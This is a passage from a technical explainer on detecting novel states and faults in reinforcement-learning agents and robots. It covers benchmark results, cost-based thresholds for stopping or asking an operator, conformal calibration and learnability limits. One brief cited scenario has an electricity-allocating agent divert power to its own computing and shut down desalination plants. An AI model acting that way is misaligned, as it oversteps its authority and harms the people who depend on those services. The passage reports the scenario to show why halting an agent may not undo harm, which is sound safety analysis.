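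PEDM's average delay was 272 steps in July and 12.5 in November, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The threshold was the maximum normal score in July and the 95th percentile of normal scores in November. The July average covers nine faults, including the hardest, while November's covers only four: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. The tasks and the severity of the faults also differed. The choice of faults cannot explain the whole gap, because PEDM's average delay in July was at least 115 steps for every fault. The lower threshold probably explains much of the rest, though neither study tried both thresholds on the same faults.

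### Faults that stay hard

The July results for single faults vary far more than the averages suggest. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault.

| Fault | What changes | Best AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | random errors in every reading | 0.999 | 0% |
| Shuffled readings | some readings appear in the wrong order | 0.999 | 0% |
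| Sensor dropout | readings drop to zero at random | 0.998 | 0% |
| Regime switch | all readings shift and vary more | 0.997 | 1% |
| Scaled dynamics | every movement is larger | 0.927 | 17% |
| Stuck actuator | an engine command repeats | 0.919 | 51% |
| Gradual drift | movements grow over 200 steps | 0.869 | 49% |
| Delayed observations | readings are up to ten steps old | 0.697 | 85% |
| Action-dependent dynamics | movements are larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

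Scaled dynamics and the stuck actuator have almost the same AUROC, but catching 95% of the faulty steps produces three times as many false alarms for the stuck actuator. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a group of faulty steps looks normal. Kernel density, which uses only the state, was the best detector for the stuck actuator. It had no information about the engine and responded to the unusual places where the lander ended up.

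Delayed observations are hard to detect because each reading is a real one from a few steps earlier, and when the lander moves slowly, it differs little from the current reading. A detector has to detect a mismatch between the readings and the agent's actions. The test is artificial in that Mittag and colleagues added the delay to a recording after the flight, so the agent had steered by current readings. A robot that steered by old camera images would probably overcorrect, which would make the fault more dangerous but perhaps easier to detect.

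Labelling partly explains the low score for action-dependent dynamics. The benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as faulty, but the fault alters movements only when the main engine fires. Suppose the engine fires on 30% of steps. A detector that scored all of those steps above every normal step, but could not tell the other 70% from normal, would have an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, close to PEDM's 0.636. But labelling doesn't explain why PEDM's delay for this fault averaged the full 334 steps.

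Delayed observations and action-dependent dynamics are missing from the main results in November, so ACTI's average of 0.958 includes neither. Mittag and colleagues wanted five levels of severity for each fault and chose them without looking at any detector's scores. They excluded combinations of fault and task where, for example, a higher setting had a smaller effect. This ruled out each of the two faults in four of the six tasks.

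In the tasks where delayed observations qualified, the best AUROC for detecting them was 0.73 in LunarLander and 0.72 in Breakout. For action-dependent dynamics, the best AUROC was 0.65 in Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, and 0.90 in Breakout, so the difficulty of detecting them depends heavily on the task.

### Injected faults and real novelty

All these faults come from a list that somebody wrote. The engineer in the Lavaland example left lava out of the reward because she didn't think of it, and she would probably leave it out of a test of the detector for the same reason. When the list is public, researchers may also tune their detectors to it. Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on whole families of fault that the detector's designers have not seen. This addresses the tuning, but someone still has to imagine the faults.

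The simulated faults are also simpler than many real ones. In the November study, each fault began at a fixed step, occurred alone and lasted until the end of the episode. A delivery robot might face a worn wheel, a dirty lens and an unfamiliar street all at once, with no clear starting point. Most of the simulated faults alter the agent's body, its sensors or the physics of a familiar scene, and none introduces a new kind of object, such as a flooded underpass.

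These benchmarks also don't measure nuisance alarms, which they count as correct detections. Danesh and Fern did report how much each fault reduced the agent's reward, which shows whether the fault did harm on average. A test for nuisance alarms would also need to include harmless changes, such as repainted walls, and count alarms on them separately.

The normal runs are probably too easy as well. In the July benchmark, they came from one agent in one simulator. Real pavements have glare, roadworks and crowds, which can produce high novelty scores even if they occurred in training. A robot's false-positive rate may therefore be well above the benchmark figure, and its engineers would need to measure it during ordinary shifts on its own routes.

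## Choosing a threshold from the costs of stopping, asking and carrying on

A detector can be worth having even if only one alarm in a thousand is true. Suppose a needless stop costs the delivery robot's owners £1 in lost time, and driving into a flooded underpass costs them £10,000. A thousand needless stops would cost £1,000, a tenth of the cost of driving into the underpass once. The right threshold depends on these costs as well as on the detector's error rates.

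### Stop or carry on

Let p be the probability of danger ahead, C_false the cost of stopping when there is none, and C_miss the cost of carrying on when there is. To begin with, assume that correct decisions cost nothing. On average, stopping costs (1 − p)C_false and carrying on costs pC_miss, so stopping is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

For the robot, the right-hand side is one in 10,001. If the probability of danger is one in 5,000, the robot should stop, even though the way ahead is almost certainly clear. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank rationally refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

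Only the ratio of the two costs matters, but Elkan warns that it is easy to measure them from different baselines. For example, a cost table published with a set of German loan data assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. Likewise, a robot that stops loses time whether or not there is a flood, so C_miss should be the cost of carrying on into danger minus the cost of stopping there. If stopping wouldn't prevent the harm, C_miss is zero or negative, and the robot gains nothing by stopping.

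### From a probability to a score

To apply this rule to a detector's score, engineers need the likelihood ratio L: how many times more often a dangerous step produces a given score than a harmless step does. (Harmless steps include the murals that cause nuisance alarms.) Multiplying the prior odds of danger by L gives the new odds, so with a base rate of b, stopping is cheaper when

L > ((1 − b)/b) × (C_false/C_miss).

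If one step in 100,000 is dangerous, the right-hand side is 99,999/10,000, or about ten, so the robot should stop only when the evidence favours danger by about ten to one. If L rises with the score, engineers can set the threshold at the score where L reaches ten.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. L at the threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve there, the rise in detection rate per unit rise in false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the slope is above ten. In the invented test from the first section, going from the high threshold to the medium one raises detection by 30 percentage points and false positives by 0.9, a slope of 33. Going from medium to low raises detection by 15 points and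 false positives by 9, a slope of 1.7. The medium threshold is therefore the best of the three. Comparing the costs directly gives the same result if the same detection rates apply to dangerous steps.

| Threshold | False alarms per 100,000 steps | Cost of false alarms | Average cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| High | 100 | £100 | £5,000 | £5,100 |
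| Medium | 1,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Low | 10,000 | £10,000 | £500 | £10,500 |

The medium threshold saves £7,000 even though only one in 1,250 of its alarms is true. The low threshold catches the most dangers but is worse than having no detector. These figures assume a cost of £1 for every flagged step. If 30 flagged steps in a row cause a single stop, engineers should count the cost of one stop, and should likewise count dangers by event rather than by step.

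### Asking as a third action

The idea of a machine that declines to decide goes back to Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*. Chow's machine read printed characters, some of them worn or smudged, and could reject a character instead of guessing. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the most probable character has probability p_max, guessing it costs 1 − p_max on average. The machine should therefore reject when

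p_max < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, and Chow returned to it in 1970 to work out how errors fall as rejections rise. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two possible answers, where c is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The machine rejects when the probability of either answer lies between c and 1 − c. If c is above one half, it never rejects, because one answer always has at least an even chance of being right, so the expected cost of giving that answer is lower than the cost of rejecting.

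Chow's rule deals with doubt between known answers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection and distinguishes it from novelty rejection, which applies to inputs unlike the training data. Most classifiers learn only to tell the known classes apart, so their confidence can't show that an input is new. An agent that uses Chow's rule therefore still needs a novelty detector for unfamiliar inputs.

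The robot can reject a decision by asking a remote operator, and it can still stop without asking. Suppose a question costs C_ask, the operator is always right, and the robot can wait safely for the answer. Asking is cheaper than carrying on when p > C_ask/C_miss, and cheaper than stopping when p < 1 − C_ask/C_false. If a question costs £0.20, the robot should carry on when p is below 1 in 50,000, stop when p is above 80%, and ask in between. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a similar rule for doctors, with one probability of disease above which they should order a test and a higher one above which they should treat without testing.

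It is often easier to find out how many questions an operator can answer than what each one costs. Selective prediction uses that limit to set the threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides for itself, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose a classifier ranks ten answers by confidence, and the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. If it gives only its top five answers, coverage is 50% and risk is zero. At 80% coverage, risk is 12.5%, and at full coverage it is 30%. Plotting these pairs gives a risk-coverage curve. If an operator can handle 12 questions an hour, each about a single step, the robot's coverage is 99.97%, and the threshold is the score that only 12 steps an hour exceed. The curve shows the remaining risk only if the test cases include the relevant kind of danger, and they usually don't include novel dangers.

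### When the helper can be wrong

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejection, whereas in learning to defer the loss depends on how well the helper would do on the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) add the model's losses on the cases it decides to the helper's losses on the rest. They prove that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the helper's loss is constant. In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the diagnosis itself even when its confidence is low.

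Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when every error costs the same. The model should defer when

p_max ≤ P(the helper is right on this case).

A model that is 70% sure should defer to a doctor who is right 85% of the time on such cases, but not to one who is right 60% of the time. If asking is a tenth as bad as making an error, the doctor must be more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the model, and the first doctor still is. Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together by adding "defer" to the possible answers and rewarding it on examples where the helper was right. A model of limited capacity can then concentrate on the cases the helper gets wrong.

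This requires a record of the helper's decisions, which hardly exists for novel states. For example, the operator may never have seen a flooded underpass through the robot's camera. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning agents that consult an expert, recommends treating an expert of unknown quality as a poor one.

Even a small operator error rate can add a lot to the average cost of asking when misses are expensive. Suppose the operator lets the robot carry on in 5% of dangerous cases but never stops it needlessly. Asking then costs an average of £0.20 + 0.05 × £10,000 × p. The table gives the average cost of each action.

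| Probability of danger | Carry on | Stop | Ask a perfect helper | Ask a helper who misses 5% | Cheapest with perfect helper | Cheapest with fallible helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £0.10 | £1.00 | £0.20 | £0.21 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 1 in 10,000 | £1.00 | £1.00 | £0.20 | £0.25 | Ask | Ask |
| 1 in 1,000 | £10 | £1.00 | £0.20 | £0.70 | Ask | Ask |
| 1 in 100 | £100 | £0.99 | £0.20 | £5.20 | Ask | Stop |
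| 9 in 10 | £9,000 | £0.10 | £0.20 | £450.20 | Stop | Stop |

The probability threshold at which the robot should stop without asking falls from 80% to about 0.16%. The lower threshold, at which it should start asking, hardly changes.

Operators also get worse as questions multiply. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulate experts who warm up and then tire, including one whose accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and declines towards 70%. Their system takes into account how many cases it has already sent to the expert before sending another. It was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage, although real operators may tire differently. If the robot's operator came to miss 30% of dangers, the robot should stop without asking when the chance of danger is above one in 3,750.

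The operator's time is also limited, and once it is fully booked, every question displaces another. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) caps the number of cases per expert in each period, and notes that balancing the load over a month is not the same as balancing it daily. Engineers can allow for the limited time by raising C_ask until the number of questions fits.

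### When stopping is dangerous or too late

A robot on a pavement can usually stop without much risk, but a car in a motorway lane can't. Suppose that stopping there causes £2,000 of harm on average, because of the traffic behind, and that driving on into a real hazard causes £10,000. Stopping then causes less harm on average only if the probability of a hazard is above 20%. With a safer response, such as slowing down and pulling onto the hard shoulder, the threshold could be much lower. Engineers therefore need to choose the response before the threshold.

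Stopping an agent may also not undo what it has done. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and their capacity returns only over days.

Some harms give no warning at all. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an irreversible action that takes no time and happens at a rate Λ, which depends only on what the agent is able to do. The chance of catastrophe over a time T is then

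1 − e^(−ΛT),

whatever the detection threshold. At one such action per thousand shifts, the chance over a thousand shifts is 63%. Only taking the action out of the agent's reach lowers it. The result follows directly from the assumption that monitoring can't affect the rate. That assumption might suit a robot that unlocks its parcel box for the wrong person, but not one that can see a flood ahead.

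Software agents take many irreversible actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleted records, sent messages and completed payments, and points out that an early mistake can limit which corrections remain possible. C_miss is higher for irreversible actions, so an agent should use a lower threshold before deleting a file than before reading one. A compulsory delay before the action takes effect would give a detector time to raise an alarm.

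### Probabilities and costs that nobody knows

The cost rule assumes that the probability of danger is calibrated, meaning that among steps rated at one in 10,000, about one in 10,000 is dangerous. Checking this takes several hundred thousand steps with that rating and a record of which were dangerous, and nobody has such a record for states the robot has never been in.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Elkan recommends setting the threshold by experiment when a model ranks cases correctly but gives inaccurate probabilities. Both methods need labelled examples. An error in a probability changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold, but at a threshold of one in 10,001, an error of a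 tenth of a percentage point can do that.

The estimated cost of a miss may be even less reliable. If flooding the robot cost £1 million, L would only have to exceed 0.1 to justify stopping. An average step would meet that threshold, and the robot should leave the depot only when the evidence favoured safety by at least ten to one. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) reports that decision makers in health care are often unaware of how they weigh misses against false alarms, or are unable or reluctant to state it. Engineers can infer this weighting from the threshold a team already uses. With a base rate of one in 100,000, a team that prefers the high threshold in the invented test treats a miss as roughly 200 to 3,000 times as costly as a false alarm. The team can then consider whether it agrees with that ratio.

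The sensitivity analysis in the table shows how changing the guesses affects the value that L must exceed and which of the same three thresholds is best.

| Base rate | Miss costs 1,000 false alarms | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 (medium) | 1 (low) | 0.1 (low) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 (high) | 10 (medium) | 1 (low) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 (no detector) | 100 (high) | 10 (medium) |

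At the middle base rate, the medium threshold is best for any cost ratio between about 3,000 and 60,000. The owners therefore don't need to know the ratio exactly, but an estimate that is off by a factor of 100 could lead them to choose a very different threshold.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, build this kind of analysis into a benchmark. An agent trained in one set of environments is placed in changed ones, and at each step it either acts or hands control to an expert. Its score combines results at six penalties for using the expert, ranging from a sixth of the average reward per action to the full amount. Across 23 methods and 19 environments, no method was consistently the best, and a large gap remained between their results and the best possible ones. To choose among candidate policies without access to the new environments, the researchers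 simulated the task in the old ones, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the learner and the fully trained agent as the expert.

Worst-case planning avoids estimating the probability of danger. The Lavaland robot, for example, took the path with the best worst-case reward. But the worst case gives little guidance if every action, including stopping, could end in disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can't tell which is which.

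Their agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of questions both fall towards zero over time, even when some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that the mentor is available whenever the agent asks and that lessons carry over between similar states. The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. With n numbers describing the state, the upper bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, but about 262,000 times as many if n is 8, as in the moon lander. An agent may do much better than this bound in practice.

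### A robot arm that could freeze

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested how much a detector could improve the safety of a reinforcement learning agent. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that picked up a box and carried it to a target, and succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. The team then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than ten centimetres.

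Three detectors were fitted to normal episodes, with thresholds at the 99th percentile of normal scores. One measured the distance to the nearest training state, another predicted several steps ahead, and the third was PEDM. Each had an average AUROC of about 0.9 for telling changed episodes from normal ones.

The fallback was to do nothing, which froze the arm. For each critical episode, the team replayed the run and froze the arm one step before the accident, then two steps before, and so on until the accident no longer happened. The detector got credit only if its alarm came before that point, which averaged 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change.

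| Change | Critical episodes out of 100 | Preventable by freezing | Critical episodes where PEDM's alarm came in time | Other episodes with a PEDM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moving by itself | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

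PEDM did best overall, raising timely alarms in about 122 of the 198 critical episodes. It also raised alarms, mainly nuisance alarms, in about 227 of the 302 episodes that needed no intervention. By the cost rule, freezing at every alarm would be worthwhile in these 500 episodes if a dropped box were more than about twice as bad as a needless freeze. The figures don't include normal episodes, where false alarms would cause more needless freezes.

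The results suggest that a detector could have made the arm safer, but Haider and colleagues never ran the detectors and the fallback together. They scored recorded alarms against the replays and assumed that freezing earlier than the last chance would also have worked. The simulator was deterministic, so the replays are more reliable than they would be on a real arm.

The fallback limited the benefit as much as the detectors did. With the moving box, freezing could prevent only 27 of 68 accidents, so even a perfect detector would have left 41. The box probably kept sliding whether the arm moved or not. A fallback that caught or blocked the box might have prevented more accidents with the same detector and threshold.

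## Setting a threshold without examples of the danger

The calculation in the previous section used a detection rate for each threshold. Engineers rarely have one for novel dangers, because they have no examples to test on. They usually have plenty of normal runs, which are enough to control false alarms but show almost nothing about how many dangers the detector will catch.

Suppose the delivery robot's novelty score averages 10 on normal steps and exceeds 20 on one normal step in 1,000. With the threshold at 20, the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The robot then meets two dangers that nobody anticipated. A flooded underpass scores about 60, so the detector catches it every time. A missing drain cover under a puddle looks like any other puddle, and the robot crossed hundreds of puddles in training. Its scores match those of normal steps, so the detector catches it only about once in 1,000 times.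 Another million normal steps would make the estimate of the false-positive rate more precise but wouldn't change either detection rate.

A novel input can even score lower than normal data. As *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes, Nalisnick and co-workers showed in 2019 that models trained to estimate the probability of data sometimes assign a higher probability to an unfamiliar dataset than to their own training data. If the novelty score is the negative logarithm of that probability, a threshold set above the normal scores will miss such a dataset.

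### Quantiles, maxima and fitted tails

The simplest method is to set the threshold at a chosen quantile of the normal scores. With 10,000 scores, only ten lie above the 99.9th percentile, so even if the steps were independent, the true false-positive rate could easily be half or nearly twice the intended 0.1%. The estimate is even less reliable if all ten scores came from one patch of glare, because they then amount to a single observation.

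Some teams instead set the threshold at the highest normal score. If scores were independent, a new one would have a one in 10,001 chance of exceeding the highest of 10,000 earlier scores. But one odd reading can determine the threshold, as happened in the moon-lander benchmark, where PEDM's alarms came late. The maximum also never falls as data accumulates, so a single sensor glitch that scored 500 would leave the robot unable to detect the flood until somebody removed that score from the record.

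Neither method works for false-positive rates much lower than one in the number of normal steps. Extreme-value methods extrapolate. The usual one, peaks over threshold, starts from a moderately high score u and looks only at how far the scores above it exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale β and a shape ξ. A larger ξ means a heavier tail, with more very high scores. If N of n normal scores exceed u, the threshold for a false-positive rate of q is

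u + (β/ξ) × [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1].

Suppose 100 of the robot's 10,000 normal scores exceed 15, and the fit gives β = 2 and ξ = 0.1. For a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, qn/N is 0.001 and the threshold is about 35. Because 10,000 scores are too few to measure a rate that low directly, the threshold depends heavily on the fit. With the same scale, it would be 29 for a shape of 0 and 45 for a shape of 0.2. An estimate of ξ from 100 excesses has a standard error of about 0.1, so all three shapes are plausible. The flood would set off the alarm at any of the three thresholds, but a patch of black ice that scored 40 would not set it off if the threshold were 45.

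The starting score u is also a compromise. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains that if u is too high, too few excesses remain and the fit varies widely from sample to sample. If u is too low, ordinary scores enter the fit and bias it. The paper credits Siffer and co-workers (2017) with extending the method to scores that arrive one at a time. Their algorithm raises an alarm for a score above the threshold and leaves that score out of the fit. If a score falls between u and the threshold, the algorithm adds it to the excesses and recalculates the threshold. It treats anything lower as normal. They also built a version for scores that drift. The user chooses q instead of setting the threshold by hand, but q controls only false alarms.

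### One peak score per run

Split conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. The "split" refers to keeping some normal runs out of training and using them only for calibration. Engineers run the detector on N such runs and record the highest score in each. If they want at most a share α of normal runs to raise an alarm, they sort the N peaks from lowest to highest and use the one in position

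k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The bound holds if new normal runs come from the same source as the N calibration runs, because a new run's peak is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. With 19 calibration runs and a bound of 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. A new normal run exceeds it only if its peak is the highest of the 20, which has a probability of 5%.

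A bound of 1% needs at least 99 runs, and a bound of one in 1,000 needs 999. With fewer runs, k is larger than N and no recorded peak is high enough to use. One robot working one shift a day would take more than two and a half years to complete 999 shifts, while a fleet of 20 would take 50 days.

Each run contributes one number, so bursts are not a problem, however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other. The method still needs a lot of data, because the 99 shifts required here contain 28.5 million steps. That is close to the figure in an earlier section, where independent steps needed a per-step alarm rate of about one in 29 million to give a 1% chance of an alarm per shift.

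The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A particular set of 19 runs may contain no difficult shifts, which would make the threshold too low. The chance that all 19 peaks fall within the lowest 90% of normal peaks is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. About one team in seven would therefore have a true false-alarm rate above 10% per run and could not tell from the calibration data. With 999 runs and the same 5% bound, the true rate would usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

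The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. If engineers calibrate in June, it doesn't apply to normal shifts in November, when the sun is low and leaves cover the pavement. It doesn't apply to harmless novelties either, so a robot that meets the calibration target exactly may still stop at every mural.

### Robots calibrated on successful runs

Several teams have used such thresholds to detect when a robot is failing at its task. They calibrate the thresholds on successful runs, so, like the designers of novelty detectors, they have no failures to learn from.

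Christopher Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, shows that detection rates can differ widely even when false-alarm rates are nearly equal. The fast detector in its Sentinel system monitors a robot that plans several actions ahead and replans before finishing them. It compares the overlapping parts of successive plans and adds up the differences over the run. Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 successful simulated runs. When robots had to close a box of an unfamiliar size, they often failed by moving erratically, and the detector caught 99% of failures while flagging 6% of successes. When they had to cover an object in an unfamiliar position, they often put the cover in the wrong place while following consistent plans, and the detector caught 12% of failures while flagging 7% of successes. Agia states that the calibration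 bounds only false alarms, and that a guarantee on detection would need failure data or assumptions about the new conditions.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, found similar differences between faults within a single task. Their detector uses the robot's commands to predict what a camera should show a few steps later, then scores how unusual the actual image is. They tested it on four tasks, two in simulation and two with a real surgical robot and synthetic tissue. For each task and camera, they set the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs, as in the 5% example above.

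They then tested the detector on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. With a fixed camera, it caught 46% of failures and raised no false alarms. In the needle-pickup task, a single fixed-camera threshold caught all 20 runs in which simulated blood obscured the view but none of the 20 in which the gripper held the needle insecurely. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 18 of those 20 insecure grasps and 96% of failures overall. The improvement came from a closer view of the instrument, which more calibration runs with the fixed camera could not have provided.

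The wrist-camera detector raised two false alarms in 80 successful runs. Both occurred in the same task, giving that task a false-alarm rate of 10%. With only 20 test runs for the task, a 10% rate is compatible with a 5% bound. When the team retrained the detector from four random starting points, its false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present a system called FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. To reduce unwanted alarms, FIPER raises one only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy is also uncertain about what to do next. The team compared several kinds of threshold on three simulated tasks and two real ones. A conformal threshold that stayed constant through the run caught 59% of failures and flagged 13% of successes. A separate quantile for each time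 step caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. The main results use the separate quantiles. The conformal guarantee does not cover these, because a small chance of an alarm at every step adds up to a much larger chance over the whole run. The team also notes that its guarantee is about recognising successes, and that a guarantee for failures would require failure data.

A newer detector from the same laboratory relies on disagreement between two separately fine-tuned copies of the robot's policy. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), it left 81% of successful runs unflagged, while two detectors that looked only for unfamiliar observations left 58% and 54% unflagged. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, was 72%, which implies that it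 caught roughly 63% of failures.

| Detector | Calibration runs per task | Successful runs flagged | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency, box closing | 50 | 6% | 99% |
| Plan consistency, object covering | 50 | 7% | 12% |
| Surgical, fixed camera | 19 | 0% | 46% |
| Surgical, wrist camera | 19 | 2.5% | 96% |
| FIPER, constant threshold | 50 simulated or 10 real | 13% | 59% |
| FIPER, quantile for each step | 50 simulated or 10 real | 35% | 91% |
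| Policy disagreement | 20 simulated or 10 real | 19% | about 63% |

The rows come from different tasks and failures, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. Except in the surgical study, some of the successful runs took place in altered conditions, where an alarm is a nuisance alarm and no guarantee applies. In Agia's box-closing test, for example, three detectors that compared camera images with those from successful runs flagged only 2% to 5% of successes with the familiar box, but every success with resized boxes.

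Ten calibration runs are too few for most of the false-alarm targets these teams chose. Under the conformal rule, ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues still aimed for 5% in a test with a real robot pushing a chair. The plan-consistency detector flagged one of ten successful runs and caught eight of ten failures. Römer and colleagues averaged FIPER's results over targets from 1% to 10%, but ten runs can support only the 10% target.

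Engineers also need the calibration runs to be normal runs by the agent itself. They already have human demonstrations from training, but calibrating on those can set the threshold too low or too high, and engineers can't predict which. When Agia calibrated on demonstrations, false alarms increased significantly, which he attributes to the robot drifting into states that the demonstrators never visited. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, however, the robots' successful runs had slightly lower peak scores than the human demonstrations, so calibrating on the demonstrations would probably have made the threshold too high and missed more failures.

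### What theorists have proved

The missing drain cover illustrates a general limit. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee better results than guessing unless it makes assumptions about which novelties matter. For example, a detector that flags 5% of normal cases leaves the other 95% unflagged, so it would never flag a novelty that produced only cases like those.

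The result depends on the premises that the designers know only the normal data and that the detector should catch every possible departure from it. The first premise is realistic for a delivery robot, but the second is too strict. The robot's owners don't care about every statistical change in its shifts, and many physical dangers do alter what the sensors record. If the designers assume that the dangers that matter cause unusual wheel slip, for example, a detector can do much better than guessing. Its guarantee then depends on that assumption, which normal runs can't confirm.

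In 2022, Fang and co-workers studied whether an algorithm trained only on normal data can approach the lowest error possible for its type of detector as the amount of data grows. The same algorithm had to succeed for every data distribution the theory allows. They extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

If normal and novel cases can overlap, no algorithm can reliably set the right threshold from normal data alone. Two cities could have identical normal data but need different thresholds. In one, no puddle hides a missing drain cover, so a robot should cross them all. In the other, most of the puddles the robot will meet hide one, so it should stop at every puddle. An algorithm given only the normal data has the same information in both cities, so it has to be wrong in one of them.

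Ruling out overlap is not always enough. Let π be the share of cases that are novel. For detection to be learnable, the theory requires that

lowest total error = (1 − π) × lowest error on normal cases + π × lowest error on novel cases.

A single detector must minimise misses and false alarms at once. A detector with one adjustable threshold usually can't, because lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The best compromise depends on where the novelties lie, which normal data doesn't show.

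The theory does allow learning in one simple case, where the number of possible inputs is finite, normal and novel inputs never coincide, and the detector can represent every way of dividing them. An algorithm can then memorise the inputs it has seen and flag all others. It never misses a novelty, and its false alarms end once it has seen every normal input. But a camera can produce so many different images that the algorithm would never see all the normal ones in practice, and the robot would stop constantly.

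These theorems rule out a method that works everywhere, but they don't show that any particular detector is poor. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) found that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. But engineers who collect normal runs don't know which case they are in, so they can't tell when they have enough data.

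### Stand-in dangers

Engineers can't measure a detection rate from normal runs, so they often create dangers to test the detector on. They can flood a test track, disconnect a sensor or alter the physics in a simulator. These tests give a detection rate for those dangers and can expose a weakness that normal data would never show, such as a fixed camera that can't detect a loose grip.

Engineers who test a detector on staged dangers may choose a threshold that suits only those dangers. Suppose every staged flood scores at least 55. Raising the delivery robot's threshold from 20 to 50 would remove nearly all false alarms and miss none of the floods, so the higher threshold would seem to have no drawback. But the detector would now miss the black ice that scored 40. As a precaution, the engineers can set the threshold using normal runs and the number of alarms operators can handle, then check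 it against the staged dangers. Missing a staged danger would show a definite gap in the detector's coverage, while catching them all would be weaker evidence that it works and a poor reason to raise the threshold.

Staged failures may also be easier to detect than real ones. Of the 320 failures in the surgical study, 90 were the robot's own mistakes, and the team induced the other 230 by changing the scene, the sensors or the controls. The wrist-camera detector caught 99% of induced failures and 88% of natural ones. The fixed-camera detector caught 57% and 20%. The two groups contained different kinds of failure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging. But a team that had tested the fixed camera only on induced failures would have overestimated its detection rate for natural ones almost threefold.

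Training on artificial novelties can cause a similar problem. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that image detectors trained on distorted copies of normal pictures failed on some other sets of new images.

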